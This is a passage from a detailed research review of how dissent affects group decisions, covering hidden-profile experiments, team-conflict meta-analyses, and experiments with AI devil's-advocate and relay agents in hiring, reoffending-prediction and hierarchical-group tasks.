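| They disagree, and nobody prefers C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagree, and one member prefers C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
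| Everyone has the full list of facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Unsurprisingly, a group does better when someone argues for the right candidate. The 26% is harder to explain, because these groups chose a candidate none of their members had wanted.

The way the facts were distributed may explain this. Suppose one member prefers A and the other two prefer B. B's supporters argue against A by mentioning A's weaknesses, each known to only one member, and A's supporter does the same with B's. As they argue, the group learns how weak both candidates are and begins to consider C seriously. If all three prefer A, nobody has much reason to mention A's weaknesses, so A still appears to have four strengths and two flaws.

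Video recordings of the discussions are consistent with this. Groups that disagreed at the start talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. Members of one group that agreed mentioned no facts; they compared preferences, found that they were the same and stopped. Groups that disagreed but had no member who preferred C still brought up 58% of the facts about C, compared with 46% in groups that agreed. Once the researchers accounted for how much a group had discussed C, the initial disagreement no longer made a detectable difference to its choice.

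Most of this effect seems to have come from fuller discussion. Groups that disagreed were also less inclined to repeat facts that everybody knew or that supported their own preference, but this explained less of the effect. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite other hidden-profile studies in which groups discussed more without choosing better, and they suspect that groups need discussion that is both fuller and less biased.

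Groups with a single dissenter succeeded about as often (44%) as groups in which all three members preferred different candidates (43%). Dissenters and majority members didn't differ in how they exchanged information, although Moscovici's and Nemeth's theories predict that the change would occur mainly in the majority. The researchers suggest that a majority of two may be too small to show this effect, or that people switch sides during a live discussion.

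The evidence that a mistaken dissenter helps is weaker than the evidence for a correct one. It comes from only 14 successful groups, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap between 7% and 26% runs from about 3 to 35 percentage points. Earlier experiments had mostly found no benefit. In Stasser and Titus's 1985 experiment, 12% of groups succeeded when two pairs disagreed, compared with 24% when everyone leaned the same way. But Stasser and Titus had tried to create disagreement by giving people different facts, and a later reanalysis found that at most 15 of their 57 groups held the intended preferences. In a 2002 study by Felix Brodbeck and colleagues, groups with a lone dissenter chose correctly 5% of the time.

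The researchers also told members that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member had information the others lacked. Real teams are rarely told this, and they may give up on a disagreement sooner if they think it is a matter of taste.

### What disagreement costs a team

Research on working teams is much less encouraging. Researchers mostly use questionnaires to ask members how often they disagree about the work (task conflict) and how much friction or anger there is between them (relationship conflict). They then correlate the answers with the team's performance. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one means teams reporting more conflict tended to perform worse.

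Three large meta-analyses of task conflict have produced three different results. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, 2013) presents one that de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn published in 2012, covering 116 studies and 8,880 groups. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2026) covers 268 samples.

| Meta-analysis | Samples on task conflict | Task conflict and performance | 95% confidence interval | Relationship conflict and performance |
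|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | 25 | −0.23 | −0.26 to −0.20 | −0.22 |
| de Wit | 95 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.04 | −0.16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 211 | −0.09 | −0.14 to −0.04 | −0.28 |

The newest and largest estimate is slightly negative. None of the three estimates supports the advice, once common in management textbooks, that arguing about the task is generally good for a team. But Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation ranges from −0.48 to 0.30 across most kinds of team, so task conflict may well help some teams and harm others.

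De Wit found that task conflict had almost no correlation with performance but a correlation of −0.45 with trust. Teams one standard deviation higher in task conflict tended to be nearly half a standard deviation lower in trust. Task conflict also correlated negatively with satisfaction (−0.24) and commitment (−0.31). His explanation is that people can take a challenge to their opinion as a judgement on their competence, even when the challenge helps the group to think. A team that argues more could therefore perform equally well while its members trust each other less.

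De Wit found that task conflict had a more favourable relationship with performance when researchers measured decision quality or financial results instead of overall performance. The relationship was also more favourable in top management teams (0.09) than in teams lower down (−0.21). Yuan and colleagues' estimate for decision quality is also positive, at 0.19, but it comes from only eight samples. Its confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.67, which is compatible with anything from a fair amount of harm to a large benefit.

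These correlations can't show that disagreement damages teams. De Dreu and Weingart note that every study they included measured conflict instead of creating it, so poor performance could have caused the disagreement. The correlation was more negative when members rated their own team's performance, and when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time. Both patterns suggest that members who feel bad about their team report both more conflict and worse performance.

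Results also depend on the questionnaire's wording. Yuan and colleagues found more favourable results in studies that asked about debates and discussions than in studies that asked about conflicts and disagreements. If two colleagues argue about an applicant and quickly settle on the better one, they may not remember it as a conflict. Questionnaires are therefore probably more likely to pick up disagreements that went badly than those that went well, whereas Schulz-Hardt and colleagues counted every group whose members started with different preferences.

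The effect of arguing about the work depends largely on whether the argument becomes personal. In De Dreu and Weingart's data, task and relationship conflict had a correlation of 0.54, and task conflict did more harm in studies where the two were more strongly correlated. Intensity also matters. De Dreu and Weingart describe an experiment by Peter Carnevale and Tahira Probst in which people thought more flexibly when they expected a cooperative negotiation than when they expected no conflict, and much less flexibly when they expected a hostile one. Unlike the team surveys, this experiment created the conflict it studied, and it suggests that a contrarian who is blunt and dismissive could undo the benefit of having a contrarian.

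In a 2012 study of 117 project teams, Bret Bradley and colleagues found that more task conflict was associated with better performance when psychological safety was high. Presumably, people who don't fear punishment for speaking can hear "you've picked the wrong applicant" as a remark about the applicant rather than about them.

Together with de Wit's figure for trust, this finding suggests that disagreement helps most where people already feel safe, but that it may reduce some of the trust that makes them feel safe. Adding dissent would then help least in struggling teams, which need it most. Both findings are correlational, so neither proves that disagreement reduces trust, but the possibility is a good reason to measure trust over more than one meeting.

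### How far the comparison with an AI holds

Most AI dissenters resemble an assigned devil's advocate, because they object on instruction and people in the chat often know it. If the human results carry over, such an AI should help a group somewhat more than having no dissenter, but less than a colleague who sincerely disagrees.

A language model may well argue more vigorously than a human devil's advocate, but that would not necessarily close that gap. In Nemeth's compensation experiment, the advocate and the authentic dissenter used the same arguments, so weak arguing can't have caused it. Participants also read those arguments rather than debating them face to face, much as people read an AI's objections in a chat.

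Some instructions for AI assistants already reflect this research. Product on Purpose's *Authentic Dissent*, for example, tells the model not to present its own contrarian view as authentic dissent. For high-stakes decisions, it recommends finding a person who really disagrees.

An AI may even do worse than a colleague playing devil's advocate, because the team might see it as an outsider. Research on minority influence suggests that people are less open to dissenters they see as outsiders. In a 1984 experiment by Anne Maass and Russell Clark, heterosexual participants who heard a debate on gay rights were less influenced by gay speakers than by heterosexual ones.

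The comparison is much weaker for an AI that has read every file and reports that the second applicant looks better. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues mention two experiments from the 1990s in which a lone dissenter who held all the information helped groups solve the hidden profile. They suggest that other members may have treated this person as more competent. An AI with all the files is in much the same position if it reports its own assessment. It would then be more like the member who prefers C than the devil's advocate, and the group's success rate might be closer to 62% than to 26%. The rate could still fall well below 62%, because that member was a person with a vote whose agreement the group needed.

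The harms may not carry over well to AI dissenters either. If trust falls because people take a colleague's objection as a judgment of their competence, an AI's objection might damage trust less. The AI isn't competing for anyone's job, and two colleagues who both dislike its objection have no new reason to quarrel with each other. But its lack of standing in the group could also make it a poor ally, and Allen and Levine's experiment doesn't show that a machine would give the same support as the man in thick glasses did.

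Researchers could use Nemeth's design to test directly how much of this depends on the role. They could post the same AI message in two sets of groups, telling one set that the AI must always oppose the majority and the other that it compared the applicants and prefers the second applicant. If people respond to AI dissenters as they do to human ones, those told that the AI compared the applicants should consider more alternatives. If the task had a correct answer, the researchers could also check whether those people chose better.

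## Experiments on decision accuracy with an openly artificial devil's advocate

Chiang and colleagues ran the first substantial experiment in which groups knew that an AI was assigned to object and their decisions could be checked for accuracy. In the experiment, 350 people in 120 online groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from a risk model that was often wrong. One of the four versions of the agent improved accuracy, and the people who worked with that version gave their teammates the lowest ratings.

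### A flawed adviser and its critic

Groups started with three members. They saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race, criminal history and current charge, taken from real records in the public COMPAS dataset. Each member first predicted alone whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. The group then saw a prediction from RiskComp, a model the researchers had built for the experiment. Members discussed the case in a text chat and predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

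The researchers deliberately made RiskComp unreliable by removing all Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult crimes from its training data, so that it would be unfamiliar with such cases. Each group judged eight defendants, two of them from the unfamiliar category. RiskComp's predictions were correct for 37.5% of the unfamiliar defendants and 62.5% of the others, or about 56% overall. But participants had first practised on eight other defendants, none from the unfamiliar category, and had seen RiskComp get six right, which led them to trust it more than its accuracy justified.

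The devil's advocate was a separate AI running on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that is now several generations old. It appeared in the chat as a red skull, and the researchers told participants what it was for. They varied what the agent objected to and how often it spoke:

| | Speaks once, at the start | Replies throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the group's initial majority | 23 groups | 17 groups |
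| Objects to RiskComp | 28 groups | 28 groups |

Another 24 groups had no agent.

An agent that spoke once opened the discussion with three critiques of fewer than 20 words each, such as "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" The interactive agent instead went through up to three steps after every message from a participant:

1. It classified the intent of the message as analysis of the case, a question to teammates, or neither. Unless the message was analysis, it stayed silent.
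2. It classified the stance of the message. If the writer disagreed with the position that the agent was there to oppose, it again stayed silent.
3. If the writer agreed with that position, the agent took the whole discussion so far and wrote one or two sentences challenging the writer's reasoning.

Suppose RiskComp predicts that a man will reoffend, and the agent's job is to challenge RiskComp. The agent objects when a group member writes that the man will reoffend because he has 19 previous crimes. It does not object when a member writes that he is old enough to have settled down, or asks what everyone thinks.

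The two targets overlap more than they appear to in the table. There are only two possible predictions, so when RiskComp agrees with the group's initial majority, both kinds of agent argue for the same answer. They differ only when RiskComp contradicts that majority. The agent that challenges RiskComp then argues for the majority's answer, and its interactive version objects to members who have sided with RiskComp. This agent is dissenting from the group only if the group has since moved to RiskComp's prediction; otherwise it is defending the group's initial opinion against RiskComp.

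### What happened to accuracy

Only the interactive agent that challenged RiskComp produced a statistically significant gain over groups with no agent. The coefficient was 0.135, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.269. The p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. This is the probability of a result at least this large if the agent made no difference.

This coefficient is measured in standard deviations of a single decision. Because groups judged different defendants, the researchers scored each decision against those of other groups that had judged the same person, then averaged each group's eight scores. The standard deviation of a decision that is either right or wrong is at most about 0.5. If the effect was similar for every defendant, the gain was therefore at most about 7 percentage points, or one extra correct decision in fifteen. The interval runs from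 almost zero to about 13 points. The gain looks larger relative to the differences between groups, whose average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25.

It isn't clear how the agent produced this gain. Groups could decide correctly more often only by following RiskComp more when it was right or overruling it more when it was wrong, and the interactive challenger didn't significantly change either rate.

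None of the four agents made groups significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, the failure that challenging RiskComp was meant to prevent. Interactive agents did slightly better at this than agents that spoke once, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.063). The agent that criticised RiskComp once, at the start, may have made groups follow it more when it was right (0.200, p = 0.062). Perhaps a weak objection led people to check the recommendation and find that it was sound, but the result could also be noise.

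Most of the accuracy gain came from defendants of the kind RiskComp had trained on (0.122, p = 0.069). On the unfamiliar defendants, where RiskComp was usually wrong, the agent did not reliably help. Yet these were the easiest cases for a critic of RiskComp, because a group that always reversed its advice would have been right more than 60% of the time. Chiang and colleagues point out that the agent had access only to RiskComp's predictions, not to information about the gap in RiskComp's training data, so it could not focus its objections on the unfamiliar defendants. Each group also judged only two unfamiliar defendants, so the estimates are imprecise.

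### How solid the gain is

A single p-value of 0.047 is weak evidence when four treatments are compared with one control. If none of the agents had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Sharing a control group lowers that figure somewhat. A common, fairly strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, and 0.047 is well above that. The researchers also tested two measures of reliance, which gave them more opportunities to get a significant result by chance.

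The results also don't establish that challenging RiskComp improves accuracy more than challenging the majority does. One comparison reached significance and the others did not, but that doesn't show that the effects differ. When the researchers compared the two targets directly, groups whose agent challenged RiskComp were more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). Whether the agent spoke once or throughout made no detectable difference to accuracy.

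Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may not have argued well enough to persuade a majority, or that its objections lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. Discussions were indeed shorter when the interactive agent challenged the majority than when it challenged RiskComp. But the small number of groups explains the missing effect about as well. Only 17 groups had the interactive agent that challenged the majority, so the same gain of 0.135 would have had a p-value of roughly 0.08. The experiment does not show whether objecting to a majority helps, harms or does nothing.

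Some people also dropped out, and the researchers removed others for inactivity, so some groups finished with two members. Nobody recorded why people left. If those who found the agent most annoying were more likely to leave, results from the remaining groups would make it look better than it was.

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from the objections. Groups with the interactive challenger wrote about 198 more words than groups with no agent, so they may have benefited from spending longer on each case. The interactive agents also invited particular members to speak and corrected misreadings, such as the belief that a 21-year-old defendant was a juvenile, although their instructions didn't ask for either. A human chair could do both without ever disagreeing with anyone.

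This result is hard to apply elsewhere mainly because it involves RiskComp. At best, the successful agent corrected people's trust in another machine, and the practice round had inflated that trust. Three colleagues choosing between job applicants usually have no risk model. The relevant conditions for them are the two in which the agent objected to the majority, and neither had a clear effect.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested individuals who saw predictions from a panel of AIs. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to agree with the rest of the panel but did not consistently make people more accurate. In some comparisons, including one on reoffending, people did better when the panel was unanimous, which is to be expected if unanimous panels are more often right.

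### Better decisions, lower opinions of teammates

The evidence that the interactive challenger lowered people's ratings of the information they got from teammates is stronger than the evidence that it raised accuracy. Participants rated their satisfaction with this information from 1 to 5. Average satisfaction with its usefulness was 4.41 with no agent and 3.82 with the interactive agent that challenged RiskComp, a drop of about 0.7 standard deviations (p < 0.001). Satisfaction with its precision fell from 4.39 to 3.94.

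These participants also rated their own performance lowest of any condition, at 4.11, although their groups were the most accurate. This was significantly lower only than the 4.42 from people whose agent had criticised RiskComp once. Other measures of workload, such as effort and frustration, hardly differed between conditions.

Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused discomfort or discord. That would fit the older experiment by Schweiger and colleagues, in which organised disagreement improved recommendations but left groups less satisfied. A less worrying explanation is that the agent challenged members' reasoning whenever they sided with RiskComp, and someone who has just watched an AI criticise a teammate's argument may reasonably conclude that the argument wasn't very precise. Reoffending is also hard to predict, so a person who rates their own performance 4.1 out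 of 5 may still be overrating it, though by less than everyone else.

The survey covered teammates' information but not trust or psychological safety, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Ratings of the agent didn't fall as ratings of teammates did. Participants rated the interactive agents as more collaborative and of higher quality than the ones that spoke once.

Participants showed less goodwill toward the agent in the chats than in their ratings. Some said the agent asked interesting questions. Others gave up on it when it repeated itself ("Let the devil dance by its own") or told them to consider facts that the task didn't provide. The agent also took time to work through its steps, so its replies sometimes arrived after the conversation had moved on. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it is hard to say how much that would reduce the damage to teamwork.

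### Later group experiments

Very few experiments since then have scored the accuracy of groups with an openly artificial objector. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, from August 2026, still cites Chiang and colleagues for the effect on team decisions and calls adversarial agents largely unstudied in design work. Other recent experiments are similar, but each differs in one respect. Yan and colleagues found that a contrarian AI improved performance on an analytical task, but participants didn't know it was an AI. Lee and colleagues studied groups making decisions that had no correct answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) scores accuracy, but its mixed condition groups one person with two language models, each assigned to argue one side.

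*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, which Chiang and Yin co-wrote, is the closest follow-up. It used GPT-5 in a hidden-profile task where groups of three chose between candidates for a faculty job. After each message, the model scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It then took the highest-scoring action if the score exceeded 70 out of 100. The score for devil's advocacy rose when members agreed quickly without objections and fell if someone had recently objected. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could argue for a rival candidate only from what members had already said.

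Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate. When the AI posted to the whole group, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the result was the same when it messaged each member privately. The gain was much larger than in the reoffending experiment, and the evidence for it is stronger (p = 0.009 with the two AI conditions combined).

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from objections. Nearly everyone saw a summary, while 76% of participants in the public condition and 56% in the private one saw a devil's advocate message. Accuracy was the same in both conditions despite that gap, which is some reason to doubt that the objections caused most of the gain.

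The scoring may also exaggerate the improvement. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Groups with the AI had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, whether right or wrong. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the third member when two were already right, which a clear summary could do at least as well as an objection. The difference might have been smaller if the researchers had scored majority votes, as in the reoffending experiment.

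These groups were more accurate, and their members rated mutual respect, the flow of discussion and their workload about the same with and without the AI. So the trade-off that Chiang and colleagues found in 2024 isn't inevitable. Perhaps GPT-5 was less irritating, or the AI objected less often. The summaries may also have made up for the objections.

A master's thesis gives some support to that last possibility. Hsu (2026), in *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, added an AI to groups of three in a messaging app. One version asked members for information, another pulled together what they had said, a third did both, and in a control condition the AI did not intervene. The questioning agent drew out more unshared facts but increased members' mental load and made their decisions worse. The control groups were the most accurate. Combining the two functions offset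 some of the harm from the questions. Hsu's agent asked questions without opposing anyone, so this is indirect evidence about objections, but it suggests that an AI can bring out more facts than a group can use.

AI facilitation doesn't reliably improve decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that a GPT-4o facilitator had no significant effect on the final choice in an experiment with 281 groups. The later experiment may have succeeded because of its devil's advocate messages, but its newer model or different task could also explain the result.

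The largest gain came from an AI that was not told to object. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave 81 teams a version of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' task, in which a group chooses an airline pilot from four candidates. Members talked face to face and could use a laptop to consult Alex, a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. In some teams, Alex had every fact about the candidates and recommended the right one, whom few members preferred at the start. In others, it had only the facts that a third human member would have had, and it recommended a wrong candidate. Teams didn't know which version they had.

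| Team | Chose the right candidate |
|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Three people and a fully informed AI | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Two people and a partly informed AI | 8 of 28 (29%) |

In the first and last rows, 14 of the 15 successful teams had a member who preferred the right candidate from the start. With the fully informed AI, success no longer depended on having such a member. An authentic dissenter should have roughly the same effect. University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* (2026) attributes this effect to the AI's tendency to recommend the option that members most rejected.

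The facts may have mattered more than the disagreement. Of the 22 teams that got the complete list of facts from the fully informed AI, 18 chose correctly, compared with only 1 of the 6 teams that didn't get it. More thorough teams may have been more likely to ask for the list, which could explain some of the difference. But members had only ten minutes to memorise their own facts, so a complete list would have been useful whatever the AI recommended.

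Teams with the partly informed AI questioned it more, trusted it less and followed its recommendation 41% of the time, compared with 79% for the fully informed one. They were right to be wary of the recommendation, but they also failed to use the facts that came with it, some of which no human member had. Zercher and colleagues argue that people discounted these facts because nobody in the team could confirm them. If so, an AI will have the most trouble persuading a group when it provides information that no one in the group has.

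## Experiments in groups where some members hold power over others

Most of the groups described so far consisted of equals, but some members of a hiring panel may hold power over others. The third colleague, who has typed very little, could be a trainee, and the other two could soon be deciding whether to renew her contract. Objecting could hurt her chances, so she may have the most to gain from an AI that objects in her place. Lee and colleagues tested two AI dissenters in groups with this kind of imbalance. Junior members were more satisfied when the AI raised only its own objections. When it also posted the junior members' private objections as its own, they felt less safe and more marginalised, which is the opposite of what its designers intended.

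### Three seniors and one junior

The researchers recruited 96 Korean adults (average age 27) and randomly assigned them to 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group held two 20-minute text chats, one about which employee to promote to team leader and one about which contractor to hire. Each task offered a safe option with a long record, an ambitious option that might bring quick and visible results, and a middling one.

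The seniors and the junior disagreed because they had read different instructions. Seniors read that they were responsible for the company's long-term stability and reputation, while juniors read that they needed to prove their worth with a bold decision. In the promotion task, juniors rated the ambitious candidate 5.96 out of 7 and the safe one 2.42. Seniors preferred the safe candidate, but less strongly, rating the safe one 5.28 and the ambitious one 4.01.

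The seniors also appeared to control part of the junior's pay. According to *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, seniors expected a 20,000-won gift card and juniors a 15,000-won one. The seniors could add up to 5,000 won (three to four US dollars) if they thought the junior had contributed well. Everyone knew this before the discussion, but the researchers eventually paid all participants 20,000 won. The bonus was small, but it affected some people. *Voice for the Voiceless*, an earlier draft of the 2026 paper, quotes a junior who tried to persuade the seniors "without offending them" because they controlled the bonus.

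The experiment can't separate the effect of power from the effect of being outnumbered. Every junior faced three people who disagreed, and there were no groups of equals for comparison. The researchers also didn't ask participants how much power they felt they had.

### Two ways of adding dissent

Each group held one chat with an AI and one without, in varying order. In half the groups, the AI posted only its own counterarguments. In the other half, it also relayed the junior member's messages. Both systems ran on GPT-4o, and everyone could see which messages came from the AI.

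After every eight human messages, the counterargument system went through three steps:

1. It summarised the position that at least two of the four members shared, along with their reasons.
2. It wrote a reply that began by agreeing with something the group had said and then gently raised a doubt, usually as a question.
3. It compared the reply with its own earlier messages to avoid repeating itself.

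In one example, the group favours an experienced candidate. The AI replies that experienced, stable people may suit a public enterprise, but that this depends on the company and the role, and asks what the others think.

The relay system worked the same way, except that when a private message from the junior was waiting, the AI posted a reworded version of it instead. Juniors relayed about three opinions each. A typical chat had around 60 human messages, enough for seven or eight AI posts, so most of the AI's posts were probably its own even in these groups.

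When Lee and colleagues first described the relay in 2025, they expected it to make juniors feel safer, because nobody could trace an objection back to them.

### One experiment reported twice

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* reports on 48 people in 12 groups and covers only the counterargument system. The 2026 paper reports on 96 people in 24 groups, with 12 groups for each system. The first sample is almost certainly half of the second, although the papers look like a first study and a larger follow-up.

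In the 2025 report, juniors who had the counterargument system rated psychological safety 4.08 on average (SD 2.15), while seniors rated it 6.17 (SD 0.91). All four figures are identical in the 2026 paper. The 2025 scores for satisfaction and opinions of the AI also match the averages of the corresponding items in 2026. The later paper doesn't cite the earlier one, so a reader could easily mistake the two for independent evidence that counterarguments help juniors.

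### What happened to the juniors

The table shows how juniors' ratings changed from the chat without an AI, in points on a seven-point scale. These are not standardised coefficients.

| Junior's rating | AI posts only its own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | −0.01 | −1.40 |
| Feeling marginalised | −0.53 | +0.96 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | +1.17 | −0.63 |
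| Satisfaction with the process | +0.89 | −1.08 |
| Own influence on the outcome | +0.43 | −1.24 |
| Support from teammates | +0.01 | −1.04 |

With the counterargument system, juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied, but no safer. The changes in perceived influence and support were not statistically significant. The 2025 report's conclusion mentions "promising outcomes in psychological safety", which its data don't support.

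Seniors were also slightly more satisfied with the outcome when the AI posted counterarguments, by about 0.4 points, so the objections don't seem to have annoyed the people they were aimed at. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the devil's advocate lowered people's ratings of their teammates, but it could challenge someone after every message. Here the AI asked a gentle question after every eight messages, which may be much easier to put up with.

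Neither system visibly changed what groups decided. Groups chose the seniors' option in 19 of 24 promotion decisions and 20 of 24 contractor decisions, or 81% overall. They chose the junior's option three times, all in the promotion task. In the other four contractor decisions, they chose the middling option, which juniors rated almost as highly as the ambitious one (4.71 against 5.00), so some of these juniors may have got much of what they wanted.

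Lee concludes that neither system was enough to shift outcomes. But with only 12 groups per system, even a fairly large shift could have gone undetected. The decisions had no correct answer, so a group that ignored both the junior and the AI may still have decided well.

Juniors who had the counterargument system were therefore more satisfied with decisions that still mostly went against them. Perhaps they found it easier to accept losing once somebody had made the case for the other side. But the AI may also have made the hierarchy more comfortable without giving juniors more say. Lee warns that organisations may adopt such systems in ways that serve the majority, and a company that measured only satisfaction could not tell if this had happened.

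### Why relaying backfired

Seniors often ignored the AI, and one said in an interview that its words carried "less weight" because it wasn't a person. The junior loses nothing personally if the AI wrote the objection itself, but if it was passing on her message, she watches three colleagues dismiss it and can't defend it without revealing that she sent it.

Juniors described roughly that. One had expected an opinion to get more recognition if the AI presented it, and felt "a little intimidated" when it didn't. Another noticed that the team didn't care much about the AI's opinion and didn't respond to messages sent through it. A third had hoped the AI would count as one more person on the same side, and put its actual impact at "about 0.5 people".

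The seniors' ratings fit this explanation. Their psychological safety averaged 5.81 with the relay and 5.78 with no AI. The seniors didn't know the relay existed, so whatever upset the juniors was probably something only the juniors knew.

But only the juniors had to operate the relay, and it was awkward to use. The AI might not relay a private message until the group had posted several more. One junior said people ignored the AI's question because it returned to a discussion that had already ended. The AI was also instructed to present the opinion gently or ask a question, which could soften a firm objection. Another junior found the AI's arguments too weak. Juniors had to follow the discussion, decide what to say openly and what to send privately, and impress the people deciding their bonus. They reported more mental effort and time pressure than without an AI, although neither increase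 was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The AI also mixed the junior's opinion with other opinions when relaying it. Seniors noticed that the AI's position shifted as the group's consensus did, and they found it less credible as a result. In Moscovici's colour experiment, dissenters who wavered had almost no influence. A junior who argues steadily for one candidate loses the benefit of consistency if she speaks through an AI that also argues against whatever the group currently thinks.

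The offer of a secret channel could also have done some harm, because telling a junior that she can object in secret implies that objecting openly is dangerous. Juniors with the counterargument system got no such hint. To test this, researchers could tell some juniors about a relay and then say it was unavailable. If their sense of safety still fell, the seniors' dismissal of relayed messages couldn't be the whole explanation.

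The interviews can't show which of these causes mattered most, because the researchers reviewed the transcripts only briefly, looking for themes that might explain the numbers. At least one quotation also seems misplaced. The 2026 paper uses a junior's remark about no longer being the only dissenter to help explain why the relay disappointed people, but the earlier draft attributes it to a group that had only counterarguments, which makes much more sense.

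Older research suggests that hiding a speaker's identity can weaken an argument even when no AI is involved. *The Eyes Have It* (McLeod, Baron and colleagues, 1997) compared groups that met face to face with groups that used computers, either anonymously or under their names. The results challenged the theory that meeting by computer improves decisions by making it easier for people to express themselves. In *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making* (2000), McLeod argues that anonymity removes some tools of persuasion. Anonymous groups in that study worked harder to make their messages persuasive and found ways to label one another, and anonymity had no significant effect on how many groups reached consensus.

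Anonymous dissent can still change minds. In *Anonymity effects in computer-mediated communication in the case of minority influence*, researchers simulated an online group discussing North African immigration. A strongly pro-immigration minority changed participants' opinions whether users were anonymous or identifiable. But those participants believed they were hearing from members of their own group, while seniors who read a relayed message thought that no one in the group held the opinion it expressed.

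### Who owns a relayed objection

Lee argues that designers confuse anonymity, which protects a speaker from being identified, with authenticity, which means that the contribution still feels like the speaker's own. The relay kept speakers anonymous but made their contributions feel less like their own.

Some juniors had concerns about the AI relaying their opinions. One complained that it had expressed an idea "too formally". Another asked who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. A third expected the seniors to remember only the AI and give the junior no credit for a good point. But one junior thought that an opinion would have a better chance if it came from the AI, and would earn the junior more recognition. It is hard to see how the junior could be recognized while the relay stayed secret, since the seniors wouldn't know whose opinion it was.

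The researchers kept the relay secret from seniors to study how juniors experienced it. That is reasonable for an experiment, but employees in a real workplace would probably find out about such a feature quickly. If only one person in the chat disagrees, the others could also easily guess who sent an objection.

Seniors who knew about the relay might behave quite differently. Several participants said they might have paid more attention to the AI's messages if they had come from a person, so knowing that any message could be a colleague's might make seniors read more carefully. It might also lead them to assume every AI objection was the junior's and hold it against her. If a team discovered only later that a colleague had been speaking through the AI, its members would have good reason to trust both the colleague and the AI less. The experiment can't show which of these would happen.

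The majority could also misuse a relay they knew about. Lee and colleagues warn that people who already dominate a discussion could use anonymous messages to reinforce their position. Three seniors with access to the relay could make it seem that the AI independently supported their view.

How much a junior gains from the relay depends on how dangerous it is to disagree openly. In this experiment, a junior risked at most 5,000 won and the disapproval of three strangers who knew her only by a nickname. She needed little protection but still had to put up with the delay, the extra work and the loss of credit. Lee and colleagues suggest that a relay might still be worthwhile in organisations that punish dissent severely. That seems plausible, but the juniors in this experiment faced nothing that severe.

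If the main problem is that people ignore the AI, the group could be required to respond to it before voting. Lee and colleagues propose asking each member for a short reply to the AI's objection. They also suggest letting the sender edit the reworded message and choose when to post it. These changes address problems that juniors described, but the researchers haven't tested whether they work. A compulsory reply could also become a formality if the three seniors each write only that they have considered the point.

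### How much weight the numbers can bear

Only 12 juniors used each system, and the researchers measured psychological safety and marginalisation with one statement each. For psychological safety, they used "I feel comfortable expressing my opinions in this group" instead of Edmondson's full questionnaire, so the score depends heavily on how each junior read that statement. A junior who was comfortable writing to the AI but not to the seniors could fairly have disagreed with it. One junior did say that the anonymity made it more comfortable to speak through the AI, and the score might not reflect that benefit.

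The number of comparisons is another concern. Juniors rated 14 aspects of their experience, apart from their opinions of the AI, and the researchers compared each system with no AI on all of them. Even if neither system had an effect, one or two of those 28 comparisons would probably have been significant by chance. The relay's effects on safety and marginalisation are large enough to survive a strict correction for multiple comparisons, as is the effect of counterarguments on satisfaction with the outcome. The drop in marginalisation from counterarguments is not large enough, so it is the weakest of the main findings.

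Even the stronger results are probably less certain than they look. The statistical model assumes that juniors' and seniors' answers vary by the same amount, but juniors' safety ratings varied about twice as much. Because there were three times as many seniors, their steadier answers had more influence on the model's estimate of random variation, which probably makes the margins of error for juniors too small.

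The overlap between the two reports also helps check the drop in safety. The 2026 paper reports an average of 4.25 for all 24 juniors when they worked without an AI. The 2025 report gives 3.67 for the 12 who also used the counterargument system, so the 12 who also used the relay must have averaged about 4.83.

| Juniors' psychological safety | Without an AI | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Counterargument groups | 3.67 | 4.08 |
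| Relay groups | about 4.83 | 3.17 |

In the chat without an AI, juniors in the relay groups gave ratings more than a point higher than the other juniors did, although the researchers had assigned people at random. If those ratings happened to be unusually high, part of the later drop could be a return to normal. In a simple comparison, the two groups' scores with an AI, 3.17 and 4.08, don't differ significantly with so few people (p is about 0.25). The researchers' own analysis also uses each junior's change from the chat without an AI, a more sensitive test. The relay probably did make juniors feel less safe, but a drop of 1.40 points may well overstate the effect.

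The claim that relaying increased participation is much weaker. Lee and colleagues write that juniors sent messages more often with the relay, but the juniors averaged 15.15 messages with it and 15.00 without an AI. Juniors typed more with the relay, at 709 characters compared with 578, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. According to *Voice for the Voiceless*, seniors also typed more in these groups, and the juniors' share of the conversation didn't reliably change.

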